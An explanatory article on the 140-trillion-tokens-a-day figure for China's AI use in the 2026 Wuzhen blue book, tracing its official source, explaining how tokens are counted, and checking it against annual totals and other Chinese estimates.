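# The 2026 Wuzhen blue book's figure of 140 trillion AI tokens a day in China

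## Background: the Wuzhen blue book and what a token is

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a government research institute, released two annual reports on the internet at a conference in Wuzhen, a town in the eastern province of Zhejiang. The report on China gave a figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for the country's use of artificial intelligence. A token is the unit of text, image or sound data that an AI model reads or produces; in English text it is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. According to state television's one-sentence account of the claim, which appears in 中国网's *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026), China's average daily token calls (日均词元调用量) climbed to 140 trillion in March 2026, a more than thousandfold increase in two years.

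The figure was already seven months old. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, had given it to reporters in Beijing on 24 March, according to Zhu's story for the business news service Yicai, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*.

### The conference and the blue books

China has held the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen every year since 2014. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data security, organises it with the provincial government. In 2022 the conference also became an international organisation based in Beijing. Much of the programme is speeches and company exhibits. The conference has high political standing, as shown by the premier, Li Qiang, giving the opening keynote in 2026.

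In China a "blue book" (蓝皮书) is usually an annual survey by a research institute, whereas a white paper sets out government policy. The academy has published its pair every year since 2017, so the 2026 editions are the tenth. The *China Internet Development Report 2026* has ten chapters and about 120,000 Chinese characters, and the *World Internet Development Report 2026* has nine chapters and about 110,000, according to *在乌镇，遇未来｜《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), an account of the press conference by the Chongqing news site 华龙网. They cover networks, the digital economy, online content, security and law, as well as AI, which is a large theme this year.

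The academy, which compiled the blue book, belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, the body that regulates the Chinese internet and organises the conference. The administration's head office is also the office of the Communist Party's commission on internet policy. The state news agency took an official summary from the regulator's WeChat account and ran it as 新华网's *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026). The summary describes the books as a display of new progress and achievements, and lists Xi Jinping's thinking on building national strength in cyberspace as the guide for the China volume. The token figure may still be correct, but its appearance in the blue book is not an independent audit.

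The official summary does not include the token figure, which became public through the press conference and news stories. Statements here about the blue book's contents are based on those press accounts, not on the full text.

According to press accounts, the China report compiles data from other agencies. *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026), a story on the Spanish site of the state portal China.org.cn, names the National Data Administration as a source. The report's figures for generative AI users also appear to come from another agency, the China Internet Network Information Center. The report counts 602 million users at the end of 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to 欧阳 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿丨智启乌镇时刻*. Both numbers match those in *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), a February Xinhua story on a survey by the center.

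Because the book draws on several agencies, its figures have different dates. The user count is from December 2025, the token count is from March 2026, and the count of 924 generative AI services on file with the regulator goes up to June. The services figure was out of date on the day of release, when an academy official at the press conference gave a count of 1,112 by the end of August, as 李 (2026) reported in *蓝皮书里的人工智能时代新变局*.

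Two other documents are easy to confuse with this one. One is a newer report from the Network Information Center. The Spanish story draws on both that report and the blue book, and its figure of more than 700 million AI users at the end of June comes from the newer report. The other is the *China Intelligent Internet Development Report (2026)*, also a blue book, which the research institute of People's Daily Online released in Beijing on 29 July, according to *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

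### The agencies behind the numbers

The National Data Administration (NDA) first published the 140 trillion figure. It began work in 2023 under the state planning commission, and Fortune (2026) describes it as China's main data regulator.

Like the academy, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) belongs to the Cyberspace Administration. It has surveyed internet users since 1997 and publishes two reports a year, according to the preface of its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). CNNIC's count of people can change at a very different rate from the NDA's count of tokens.

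Two research institutes under the industry ministry have also published token counts, and their counts differ. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works on telecoms and digital policy. TechNode (2026) reported that its deputy head, Wei Liang, cited the 140 trillion figure on state television in July. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) does research and consulting on the electronics and software industries.

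### How text becomes tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually by repeated merging. They start with single characters or bytes, count which neighbours occur together most often in a large body of text, join the most common pair into a new unit, and count again. After many thousands of rounds, they have a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more, in which common words have their own entries and rare words are split into pieces. Each entry has a number, and the model works on the sequence of numbers.

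Take the sentence "Tokenizers split unfamiliar words." A typical tokenizer might cut it like this, with the space attached to the word that follows:

Token | izers | split | unfamiliar | words | .

That makes six tokens for four words and a full stop. For long passages of ordinary English, the usual rule of thumb is about three-quarters of a word per token.

Chinese has no spaces, but the method is the same. The sentence 人工智能改变生活 ("artificial intelligence changes life") has eight characters. A tokenizer whose developers used plenty of Chinese text might produce three tokens:

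人工智能 | 改变 | 生活

A tokenizer with little Chinese in its vocabulary might use one token for each character, or several for a rare one, so the same sentence would count as at least eight tokens. Both splits are illustrations, and real tokenizers vary.

A token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, therefore has no fixed size, so a total across different models combines units of somewhat different size. 新华网's *财经聚焦｜"词元"何以成数博会热词* (2026), a report from a data industry fair in Guiyang, defines the token as the smallest semantic unit that a large model handles. This definition is slightly too simple, because some tokens, such as "izers" or a fragment of a rare character, have no meaning alone. The report also cites participants at the fair, including Wei Tao, a vice-president of the payments company Ant Group, as saying that the industry has no uniform standard for measuring and pricing tokens.

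The official Chinese word for token is *ciyuan* (词元), roughly "word unit". Fortune reported that Liu Liehong introduced the term at a government press conference in March and called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". The World Internet Conference (2026) compares a token to the smallest Lego brick on its website and treats token counts as an indicator of AI activity.

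### What happens in a single request

Input tokens are those a model reads, and output tokens are those it generates. The input is usually much longer than what the user typed. It includes the developer's standing instructions, any attached documents and, in a chat, the whole conversation so far, which the software resends each time because the model keeps no memory between requests.

If the instructions and first question come to 500 tokens and the answer to 300, the first exchange uses 800 tokens. The user then types a 50-token follow-up. The second request contains the original 500 tokens, the 300-token answer and the new 50, for a total of 850 tokens of input. With another 300-token answer, the second exchange adds 1,150 tokens to the count, although the user typed only 50. An AI agent, which carries out a task by calling a model many times and using tools between the calls, repeats this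 cycle without anyone typing.

The model had already processed 800 of the 850 input tokens in that second request. Providers can store the intermediate results from that processing and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. The reused tokens, called cached input, take far less computing than fresh input, and providers usually charge less for them, but a count of every token in every request still includes them in full.

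Reasoning tokens add to the output count. Many current models write out long working before they answer, trying approaches and checking results. Apps often hide this text or show only a summary, but providers generally bill it as output. For a hard question, a model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens before a 200-token answer.

For images, the software cuts the picture into small squares and converts each into a string of numbers that the model can handle alongside text. If one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 rows of 32 squares, or 1,024 tokens, about as many as 750 words of English. Sound is handled similarly, but is cut into short slices of time.

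A video's token count is the image figure multiplied by the number of frames. At the same 32-pixel setting, one frame of high-definition video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) is about 2,000 tokens, so a minute at 24 frames a second is about 2.9 million. Many systems sample fewer frames or merge neighbouring ones, which lowers the count considerably. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts a single AI-generated video at tens of millions of tokens. At 2.9 million tokens a minute, that would mean ten minutes or more of finished footage, or a shorter piece with many discarded takes. The figure seems high for a typical short clip, but a person who makes one video can still use more tokens than a person who chats for months.

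### Units and scale

Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, which often leads to translation errors. The character 万 means ten thousand and 亿 means a hundred million, so 万亿, their product, is one trillion. The blue book's 140万亿 is 140 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^14.

The Spanish and German versions are also easy to mistranslate. The Spanish story has "140 billones", and the German one, CRI's *Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), has "140 Billionen". Both are correct, because *billón* and *Billion* mean a million million. Translating either as "140 billion" in English makes the figure a thousand times too small. A quick division often reveals this mistake. The Spanish story also reports that a livestream host sold 100,000 monthly subscriptions to an AI office tool, equivalent to "2 billones" of tokens. That is 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per subscription.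 Misreading it as 2 billion would give only 20,000 per subscription, which a single long document could use up.

The following conversions are calculations, not published statistics. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 140 trillion tokens a day is about 1.6 billion a second. According to Xinhua's February story, China's 1.125 billion internet users make up 80.1% of the population, which implies about 1.4 billion residents. That works out to about 100,000 tokens a day per person, or 75,000 words by the rule of thumb for English, which is the length of a novel. Much of this is text that software sends to models, or working that no user sees.

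Dividing by AI users alone gives a higher number, about 230,000 tokens a day for each of the 602 million people in the December count. *聚焦2026数博会｜贵州：构建"算力-词元-应用"协同生态* (梁, 2026) quotes an engineer at the Guizhou branch of China Mobile, who estimated that an ordinary user who does no heavy development work uses around 2 million tokens a month, or some 67,000 a day. That is less than a third of the national average per user, and even it seems high for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions. The engineer's own platform handles about 10 billion tokens a day, mostly for businesses, and the national figure is 14,000 times as large.

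The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also said that a day's tokens equal 250 times the collection of China's National Library, which implies that the collection contains 560 billion tokens. The library holds more than 40 million items, so each would average under 14,000 tokens, closer to a long article than a book. The per-second and per-resident figures are safer to use.

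## Where the 140 trillion figure comes from and how fast use grew

Liu Liehong also gave the figure on Monday 23 March 2026, the day before his press conference, which was hosted by the State Council, China's cabinet. He told the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders in Beijing, that daily token use had passed 140 trillion that month. The World Internet Conference (2026) published the figure on its website on 25 March in a story covering both appearances, long before the academy presented it in Wuzhen.

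The press conference was called to announce a data industry summit in Fuzhou (Cheng, 2026, *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities*). Much of what Liu said was about data sets for training AI, which his agency promotes. In remarks reported for state television, he took the rise in token use as a sign that the supply of data sets was growing and that data was producing more value (陈, 2026, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*). So the number first appeared as support for the agency's own policy, and Liu did not present it as a statistical release with a method attached. That is no reason to think the number is false.

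He also gave the figure before March was over. Zhu reports that the average exceeded 140 trillion "so far this month", so it covered about three weeks at most. Later speakers left out that detail. On 16 April Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, told a briefing that daily use had exceeded 140 trillion in March, up more than 40% from the end of 2025, as TechNode (2026) reported. Both numbers came from Liu. Wei Liang of CAICT used the figure again in July, and in August a CAICT report on energy-efficient computing put it at "about" 140 trillion, according to the trade site 电脑商情在线 (2026). In September 新华网 described use as "on the order of" 140 trillion (140万亿级). In November the blue book described use as climbing to 140 trillion, without "over" or "about".

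Four state bodies have now quoted the figure, apparently all from one announcement. None gave a more precise or more recent number, although state television had by then put daily use in June at over 500 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. Repetition also made the figure's origin less clear. TechRadar's *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (2026) credited the series to the statistics bureau, which could lead readers to think that China's official statisticians had compiled it.

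### The official series

The NDA released its daily figures one or two at a time, and not in date order.

| Period | Tokens a day | Official statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | Liu Liehong, 14 August 2025 |
| Early 2025 | over 1 trillion | NDA survey report, 29 April 2026 |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | Liu Liehong, 14 August 2025 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Liu Liehong, 23 and 24 March 2026 |
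| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | Liu Liehong, 23 and 24 March 2026 |

The first and third rows come from an earlier State Council press conference, where Liu described a 300-fold rise in 18 months (TechNode, 2025). TrendForce's *China Claims No. 2 Globally in Computing Power* (2025) gives the date of that press conference. In March 2026, Liu used the same starting point and added the two newest figures. *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (王, 2026), written for the People's Daily, gives the same three figures from the NDA, for early 2024, the end of 2025 and March 2026.

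The NDA published the figure for early 2025 last, some 16 months after the date it describes, in the *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025)*, released at the Fuzhou summit. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026) gives the figure as "over a trillion" (超万亿), while *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives it as "just over 1 trillion". The Chinese wording is less precise, since it could in principle cover 1.1 trillion or several trillion.

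### How fast use doubled

A doubling time makes growth over periods of different lengths comparable. It is the number of months elapsed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one. From the end of 2025 to March 2026 the ratio is 140 ÷ 100, or 1.4. That is 0.49 of a doubling in three months, so a full doubling would take 6.2 months. The other results below use the same method and the official figures, ignoring the word "over" in them.

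| Interval | Months | Growth factor | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to early 2025 | 12 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 months |
| Early 2025 to end of June 2025 | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 1.2 months |
| End of June 2025 to end of 2025 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 months |
| End of 2025 to March 2026 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 6.2 months |
| Whole period | 27 | 1,400 | 10.5 | 2.6 months |

The doubling time for the whole period is the most reliable. If the true figure for early 2024 was anywhere between 50 and 150 billion, the doubling time would still be between 2.4 and 2.7 months, because the error is spread over ten doublings. "More than a thousandfold in two years" is a fair description of the official series.

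The doubling times for the shorter intervals are much less certain. If "over 1 trillion" in early 2025 meant 1.9 trillion, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 2.8 for 2024 and rise from 1.2 months to 1.5 for the first half of 2025. If "over 30 trillion" meant 39 trillion, the doubling time for the second half of 2025 would rise from 3.5 months to 4.4.

The doubling time for the latest interval depends as much on the dates as on the rounding. Liu's "more than 40%" could mean an increase of up to about 49%. His figure of three months is right if "the end of 2025" means the December average. If it means the last day of the year, the gap to the middle of the period he was averaging is only about 70 days. An increase of 49% in 70 days gives a doubling time of about four months.

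The series appears to show percentage growth slowing sharply, from a doubling about every five weeks in early 2025 to one every six months in early 2026. Some slowing is normal as a total gets larger. The monthly increase in daily use still grew, from about 5 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025 to about 12 trillion in the second half and 13 trillion in early 2026.

ByteDance's figures give a reason to doubt even that much slowing. The company, which is behind TikTok, makes a family of models called Doubao and sells access to them through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) gives the company's own count for March. Volcano Engine announced that count on 2 April, nine days after Liu's press conference, according to 杨 (2026), in *国产AI日均词元调用量激增*. A doubling to 120 trillion means a rise of about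 60 trillion tokens a day in one quarter, which is more than the rise of about 40 trillion in the national figure over the same months.

If the NDA and ByteDance counted the same activity, the daily total for everyone in China other than ByteDance would have fallen from 40 trillion tokens to 20 trillion while the industry was booming, which is very hard to believe. More likely, the NDA leaves out some of what ByteDance counts, or one of the national figures is wrong. Either way, the six-month doubling time is weak evidence of a slowdown.

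ByteDance's earlier counts raise the same difficulty. Doubao was handling over 500 billion tokens a day in July 2024, according to *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会 携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇* (万, 2024). Steady exponential growth between the official figures for early 2024 and early 2025 would put the whole country at about 370 billion a day that month. In March 2025 Doubao was handling 12.7 trillion a day, according to KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025), but the same method gives a national figure of only 4 to 5 trillion. Steady growth between ByteDance's own two counts would put the company at 4 to 5 trillion a day at the start of 2025, when the official count for all of China was just over 1 trillion. The official early-2025 figure therefore looks too low, and the five-week doubling time calculated from it is probably an artefact.

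### Testing the series against the total for 2025

The survey report also gives China's total for 2025, about 21,100 trillion tokens, which CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports as 21.1 quadrillion. That averages about 58 trillion a day. The total can be used to check the daily figures, which should add up to it over the year.

The official series has three points for 2025, so the days in between have to be estimated. One way is to assume steady exponential growth from each point to the next. The total for a period is then:

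days × (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In trillions of tokens:

- January to June: 181 × (30 − 1) ÷ ln(30) = about 1,540
- July to December: 184 × (100 − 30) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 30) = about 10,700

Together that makes about 12,200 trillion, or 58% of the official total.

Straight lines give a higher answer, because use then rises sooner in each half-year. The average day is simply the midpoint of the two ends:

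- January to June: 181 × (1 + 30) ÷ 2 = about 2,800
- July to December: 184 × (30 + 100) ÷ 2 = about 12,000

That makes about 14,800 trillion, still only 70% of the official total.

Rounding cannot account for the gap. Joining generous readings of all three points (1.9 trillion, 39 trillion and 109 trillion) with straight lines gives a total of about 17,300 trillion. Raising the early-2025 figure to 10 trillion to allow for ByteDance adds less than 2,000 trillion by either method, because use in those months was small compared with use in the autumn.

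The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile, but both could be correct. If use never fell during the year, the daily figures allow a total of at most about 23,800 trillion, with 30 trillion on each of the first 181 days and 100 trillion on each of the other 184. But to reach 21,100 trillion, use would have had to average at least 85 trillion a day from July to December. It would have had to jump from 30 trillion to near its year-end level within weeks and then almost stop growing.

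That is the opposite of the "exponential growth" in state television's headline. Smooth exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day over the year would average about 21 trillion a day, little more than a third of the official average.

The market research firm iiMedia Research (2026) gives its own 2025 total of 24,619.3 trillion tokens in *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告*, which is above even the 23,800 trillion ceiling. This offers a little support for a high annual total, but the figure's precision suggests that it came from a model, and iiMedia extends the same series to 2030 with equal precision.

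### What could explain the gap

The NDA does not appear to have explained the difference. 刘 and 刘 report the total right after the two daily figures, without comment. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (刘, 2026) lists it among the survey's other AI results, again without giving a method. Three explanations are possible, and they could overlap.

Liu's 2025 figure of 30 trillion is dated to the end of June, but the data behind it could be older. Moving it back to the end of March and drawing straight lines from there raises the year's total to about 19,300 trillion. A three-month error would therefore close most of the gap on the more generous method, but not all of it.

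The NDA may also have revised its estimate for mid-2025 without saying so. The accounts of the April report give figures for the start and end of the year but not for June. To match the annual total, use at the end of June would need to have been about 65 trillion tokens a day if growth was linear in each half of the year, or about 90 trillion if it was exponential, rather than 30 trillion. The problem is that national use would then have grown by about half at most between June and December, although Doubao alone went from just over 30 trillion a day in September to about 60 trillion in December.

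Wider coverage seems the most likely of the three. The annual total comes from a survey, while the daily figures probably come from another source. According to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, the previous year's edition had 14,400 valid responses from almost every industry, and AI was among the subjects added that year. A survey on that scale takes months, so the NDA could not have used it to produce an average for March before March had ended. It must have a faster source, perhaps returns from the large AI platforms. The survey may have counted use that this source misses, such as models that companies run on their own machines. The April report would then have printed numbers from two sources side by side.

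This is an inference, and the survey's other figures are little help in checking it. The survey also reports that 101.34 exabytes of data were used for AI inference in 2025 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Dividing that by the token total gives about 4,800 bytes per token, whereas a token of English text takes up about four. Most of the data must have been images, video or other bulky material, and some may have gone to systems that don't use tokens.

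If wider coverage explains the higher annual total, the March figure is probably too low for all AI use in China. The annual total is 1.4 to 1.7 times what the daily figures imply. Applying the same ratio to 140 trillion gives roughly 200 to 240 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, assuming the gap in coverage had not changed since 2025. ByteDance's 120 trillion would then be 50% to 60% of the national total instead of 86%. That range is closer to the one outside estimate of ByteDance's share. The research firm IDC, cited by KrASIA, put it at 49.2% of the tokens processed in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025.

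## What the count includes and what is not disclosed

Liu Liehong's March announcement came with little information about method. 网易's *Token中文名定了* (2026), a China Daily account of it, gives the three official figures and Liu's view of what they mean for the AI industry. It does not name the companies that supplied the data, define a token call or give the scope of the count. The article explains that both a user's question and the code a model writes become tokens, which suggests the figure includes both. But that is a journalist's explanation of the term, and the NDA may have counted differently.

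The statistic's name is also ambiguous. The last three characters of 日均词元调用量 mean "volume of calls", and software developers use "call" to mean one request to a model. State television's *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026) adds the counting word 次 ("times") to the official series, which makes it read as a number of requests. It must be a number of tokens, because 140 trillion requests a day would be 100,000 for every resident of China. The same story gives daily use in June as nearly 175 trillion, about a third of the 500 trillion that state television gave elsewhere for that month. A difference in what the two figures cover could explain the gap.

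In September, Wang Wei, who heads work on data resources at the NDA's own research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the industry had no common standard for judging how much value tokens create (*对话国家数研院王威*, 2026). He said that methods for token statistics and for metering production and consumption were still under study. The institute's next tasks include research on how to build a statistical monitoring system for the token industry.

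The NDA may still have had a working definition in March. It could have asked a few large platforms for their totals before it had a formal system, in which case each company may have applied its own rules.

### The annual data survey

The NDA does have published rules for its yearly survey of data resources, the *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). The National Bureau of Statistics approved them in January 2025, and they expire in January 2028. The survey covers government departments, laboratories, banks, data exchanges, the large companies owned by the central government and two other groups of companies.

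The survey covers software and information technology companies that work with data or AI if they have at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) in annual revenue from their main business and spend at least 10% of it on developing data technology and products. Companies in other industries need at least 100 million yuan in revenue and their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud. The survey excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

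Respondents report once a year, by 28 February, on the previous calendar year, so the March 2026 average must have come from another source.

The company forms have no line for tokens. A data company reports how many terabytes it stores, how much computing power it has, what it spends on AI and how many large models it has (those with at least about 100 million parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts). The closest item to token use is how many times a week those models are used, which doesn't show how long the requests are. Telecoms operators break down their mobile traffic by 18 types of app, from video to games, with no category for AI assistants.

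Even so, the report on the 2025 survey includes a token total, the 21,100 trillion that does not fit the daily series. The accounts by 邱 (2026), in the People's Daily group's overseas edition, and by 刘 and 刘 cover the survey's results but not its methods. The NDA may have added a question about tokens for the 2025 round, or taken the total from another source and printed it alongside the survey results. The second possibility has a precedent, since in the 2024 edition 全国数据资源统计调查工作组 took the figure for national computing power from the website of a government-backed summit, and figures on public data platforms from a laboratory at Fudan University.

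According to an appendix in the 2024 edition, the survey team grouped companies by size, drew a random sample from each group, and scaled up the answers using the total number of companies in each group. The sample included 5,911 data technology companies and 8,067 companies that use data in other industries. The rules instead call for a full survey combined with a survey of key organisations.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate data storage, since almost every company stores data, but a poor way to estimate token use if a few platforms handle most of the tokens. ByteDance may process half the national total or more, so an estimate from a sample that missed it would be badly wrong however many small companies the sample included. Any usable count needs complete returns from the largest platforms. China's statistics law forbids the NDA to publish survey data that would identify a respondent,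 but the law would not stop it from publishing the definition it uses.

### One agent task under different rules

An agent's work shows how much the definition matters. Suppose an agent starts with *c* tokens of context, such as instructions and files, and each step adds *a* tokens, made up of what the model writes and what its tools return. The software resends everything at every step, so the model reads *c* tokens in the first step, *c* + *a* in the second and *c* + 2*a* in the third. Over *n* steps the input comes to:

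n·c + a·n(n − 1)/2

With 5,000 tokens of context, 1,000 added at each step and 30 steps, the two terms are 150,000 and 435,000, and the total is 585,000. In the last step the model reads 34,000 tokens, which include everything it has read before, so only 34,000 of the 585,000 are new. Counting re-read input makes the total about 17 times as large. The example is realistic in size, since 环球网 puts one complex operation by the "lobster" agents popular in China at several hundred thousand tokens.

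The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that takes 60 steps reads 2.07 million tokens, about 3.5 times as many as one that takes 30. If agents take on longer tasks, a count that includes re-read input will rise faster than the number of steps. Some software limits this growth by summarising or deleting older material.

If the model writes 400 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step and tools return the other 600, the model writes 12,000 output tokens over the whole task. The table gives the result under five counting rules.

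| What is counted | Tokens for the task |
|---|---|
| Output only | 12,000 |
| Output, and input the first time the model reads it | 46,000 |
| All input, without output | 585,000 |
| All input and output | 597,000 |
| All input and output, recorded by both the model's maker and a reseller | 1,194,000 |

The highest total is about 100 times the lowest, although the agent did exactly the same work.

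The 140 trillion figure probably includes both input and output. Chinese providers charge for both, as 赵 (2026) explains in *统一计量口径守护AI消费权益*, an article for Legal Daily, so their billing records should contain both. They probably also count re-read input. Much of it is cached input, for which customers usually still pay, and a company that wants to advertise a large total has no reason to leave it out. (Providers delete stored results after a while, so some re-read input is not cached.)

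How much re-read input adds to the national figure depends on the share of tokens that comes from agents. If half of the 140 trillion came from tasks like the one above, leaving out re-read input would reduce the figure to about 74 trillion, ignoring output. The one-half share is an assumption, used only to show the size of the effect.

### Hidden reasoning, images and video

Counting hidden reasoning tokens raises the total, many times over when a model reasons at length before giving a short answer. Companies price this reasoning differently, according to 东方财富网's *动辄上亿的Token，到底能用多久？* (2026), a commentary that first appeared in Shanghai Observer. Their token totals may therefore be inconsistent too, particularly where customers pay a flat subscription and never see an itemised bill.

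Counting video also raises the total. The manager of a company in Guiyang that makes AI short dramas told state television that one second of 1080p video takes about 50,000 tokens, or 3 million a minute, which he described as a rough production figure. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so the equivalent at 720p would be about 1.3 million tokens a minute. This agrees well with 环球网's figure of over a million for that resolution.

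At 3 million tokens a minute, 10 million minutes of video a day would use 30 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of the March figure. An image or video service may also charge by the picture or by the second, so its output has to be converted to tokens before it can be counted. The total therefore depends on whether such services are included and how many tokens are assigned to each picture or second.

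### Whose tokens are in the total

A company's internal use can be large. 环球网 reports that staff at ByteDance, the company behind Doubao, use many tokens every day, as do Doubao's hundreds of millions of users. AI developers also run models to test them and to write training material for new ones, and including all this raises the total. If ByteDance included its own use and the NDA did not, that would help explain why ByteDance's count rose by more in early 2026 than the national count.

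"China's token use" could mean tokens that companies in China process or tokens that people in China use. The first total would include sales to foreign customers, while the second would leave those out and include Chinese users' requests to foreign models. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), an article about selling tokens abroad, reports that Saudi government agencies made detailed enquiries at the stand of MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, at an AI conference in Shanghai in July.

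The NDA's annual survey covers organisations in mainland China, wherever their customers are. If the daily figure is counted the same way, it includes use by customers abroad, so dividing it by China's population slightly overstates average use per resident.

The official figure is probably too low because it leaves out tokens from models run on private machines. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. A bank that does this on its own servers sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has nothing to report. A count that relies on the large platforms will therefore leave out the bank's tokens.

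The annual survey is more likely to find privately run models. Outside the software industry, it covers larger companies with their own data centre or private cloud, and these are the most likely to run a model privately. This supports the idea that the annual total for 2025 is high because the survey has wider coverage. The survey would still miss small companies and people who run models on their own computers.

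Resale, by contrast, can inflate the count. When a customer buys access through a reseller, the reseller, the cloud company running the model and the model's developer may each record the same request. Adding up their figures would then count each token three times. *东方财富网*'s commentary also describes cheap "transfer stations" that pass customers' requests through other people's subscription accounts, so even the model's provider may not know who the final user is.

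A data company in Guizhou may be reselling tokens, although the reports do not show whose models it uses. Its chairman told 中国城市报 (2026) that its daily token volume had grown from under 3 billion at the start of the year to between 40 and 50 billion. Even if other companies had also counted all of those tokens, the duplication would add about 0.03% to the national figure. Large cloud companies that sell other developers' models could cause much more double counting.

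The same company's figures also show why unaudited returns should be read with caution. Its chairman told state television that monthly token sales had risen 1,000-fold in seven or eight months, from tens of thousands of yuan to tens of millions. Over roughly the same period, the company's token volume rose about 15-fold. Both could be true if its first tokens sold at a very low price, but the two figures may also cover different parts of the business.

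A 2026 Peking University questionnaire, *中国词元经济优秀实践案例*, shows how the design of a form can lead to double counting. Respondents identify as producers, distributors or consumers of tokens, among other roles, and report either yearly output or yearly calls, so adding their answers together would count many tokens more than once. The questionnaire collects case studies and has no stated connection with the NDA's count. Its highest band starts at 100 billion tokens a year, which ByteDance's models were processing in little more than a minute in March.

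### Different tokenizers and the lack of a common unit

The same text can take 20% to 50% more or fewer tokens in one model than in another, according to industry sources cited by 赵. Text that comes to 140 trillion tokens with one tokenizer could come to 168 to 210 trillion with one that uses 20% to 50% more. When a developer adopts a tokenizer that splits Chinese into longer pieces, its token count falls even if its customers do the same work. The effect on growth in the national count is probably modest, because a large change would require most of the market to switch at once.

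Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily that each provider defines its own token. Zhang wants a national, industry or association standard to define the token and set rules for splitting text and for treating input, output, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and cached input. China's Metrology Law allows the state to require tests of some measuring instruments, but Zhang says token metering falls outside that law. Zhang instead proposes a published standard with independent checks on providers' records.

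It would be hard to impose one tokenizer on every model, because a model works only with the vocabulary it was trained on. It would be more practical to convert the counts. Testers could run the same texts through each tokenizer and publish the ratios. If one model used 130 tokens for text that took the reference tokenizer 100, dividing the model's total by 1.3 would put it on the common scale. Experts at the State Information Center, a government research body, have recommended a common metering rule, conversion standards and third-party checks, according to 东方财富网. CAICT has started to assess companies that sell tokens, but on their ability to deliver the service.

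In April, China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026) reported on draft standards meant to give the data market a consistent vocabulary. A definition of "token" in such a standard would help, but it would not settle whether a national total should include cached input or resold requests. In September, Wang Wei was still calling for research on basic standards for metering and classifying tokens.

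*Proposed new work item on draft Recommendation L.EE_Token* (2026), posted in May by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, proposes a framework that would use tokens to evaluate the energy and carbon efficiency of running AI models. Differences between tokenizers would complicate that evaluation too. If two models used the same electricity to process the same text, the one that split it into more tokens would have the lower energy use per token.

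## Other Chinese counts: government institutes and companies

Two institutes under China's industry ministry have published totals for daily token use in June 2026. CCID's total was over 175 trillion, and CAICT's was about 500 trillion, almost three times as much. Both are hard to reconcile with the NDA's 140 trillion for March.

### Two totals for the same month

CCID published its figure on 31 October in a report on ten trends in new industries and technologies, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). The report is mostly about smart factories, self-driving vehicles and small technology companies. State television's account of it has one sentence on token use. That sentence puts daily use at over 175 trillion tokens as of June, more than 1,000 times the level of early 2024, and the account doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

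CCID may well have taken its figure of 175 trillion from an update of the NDA's official series, although neither account of CCID's report mentions the NDA. CCID's main finding on AI is that China used more data for inference (running trained models) than for training for the first time, a result already in the NDA's survey for 2025. Of the 199.48 exabytes of data used for AI training and inference that year, 101.34 went to inference, according to CnTechPost, which leaves 98.14 for training. CCID also measures growth from early 2024, where the NDA's series begins.

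CAICT published its figure on 23 October in a joint report with a ministry laboratory and an industry alliance on the performance of commercial AI services. Daily use in June was about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to The Paper's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). The report tracks the speed, reliability, price and maximum input length of services from January to August. This kind of monitoring can't show how many tokens customers use, so the 500 trillion figure must have another source. Neither The Paper nor 凤凰网科技, a technology news desk that also covered the report, gives one.

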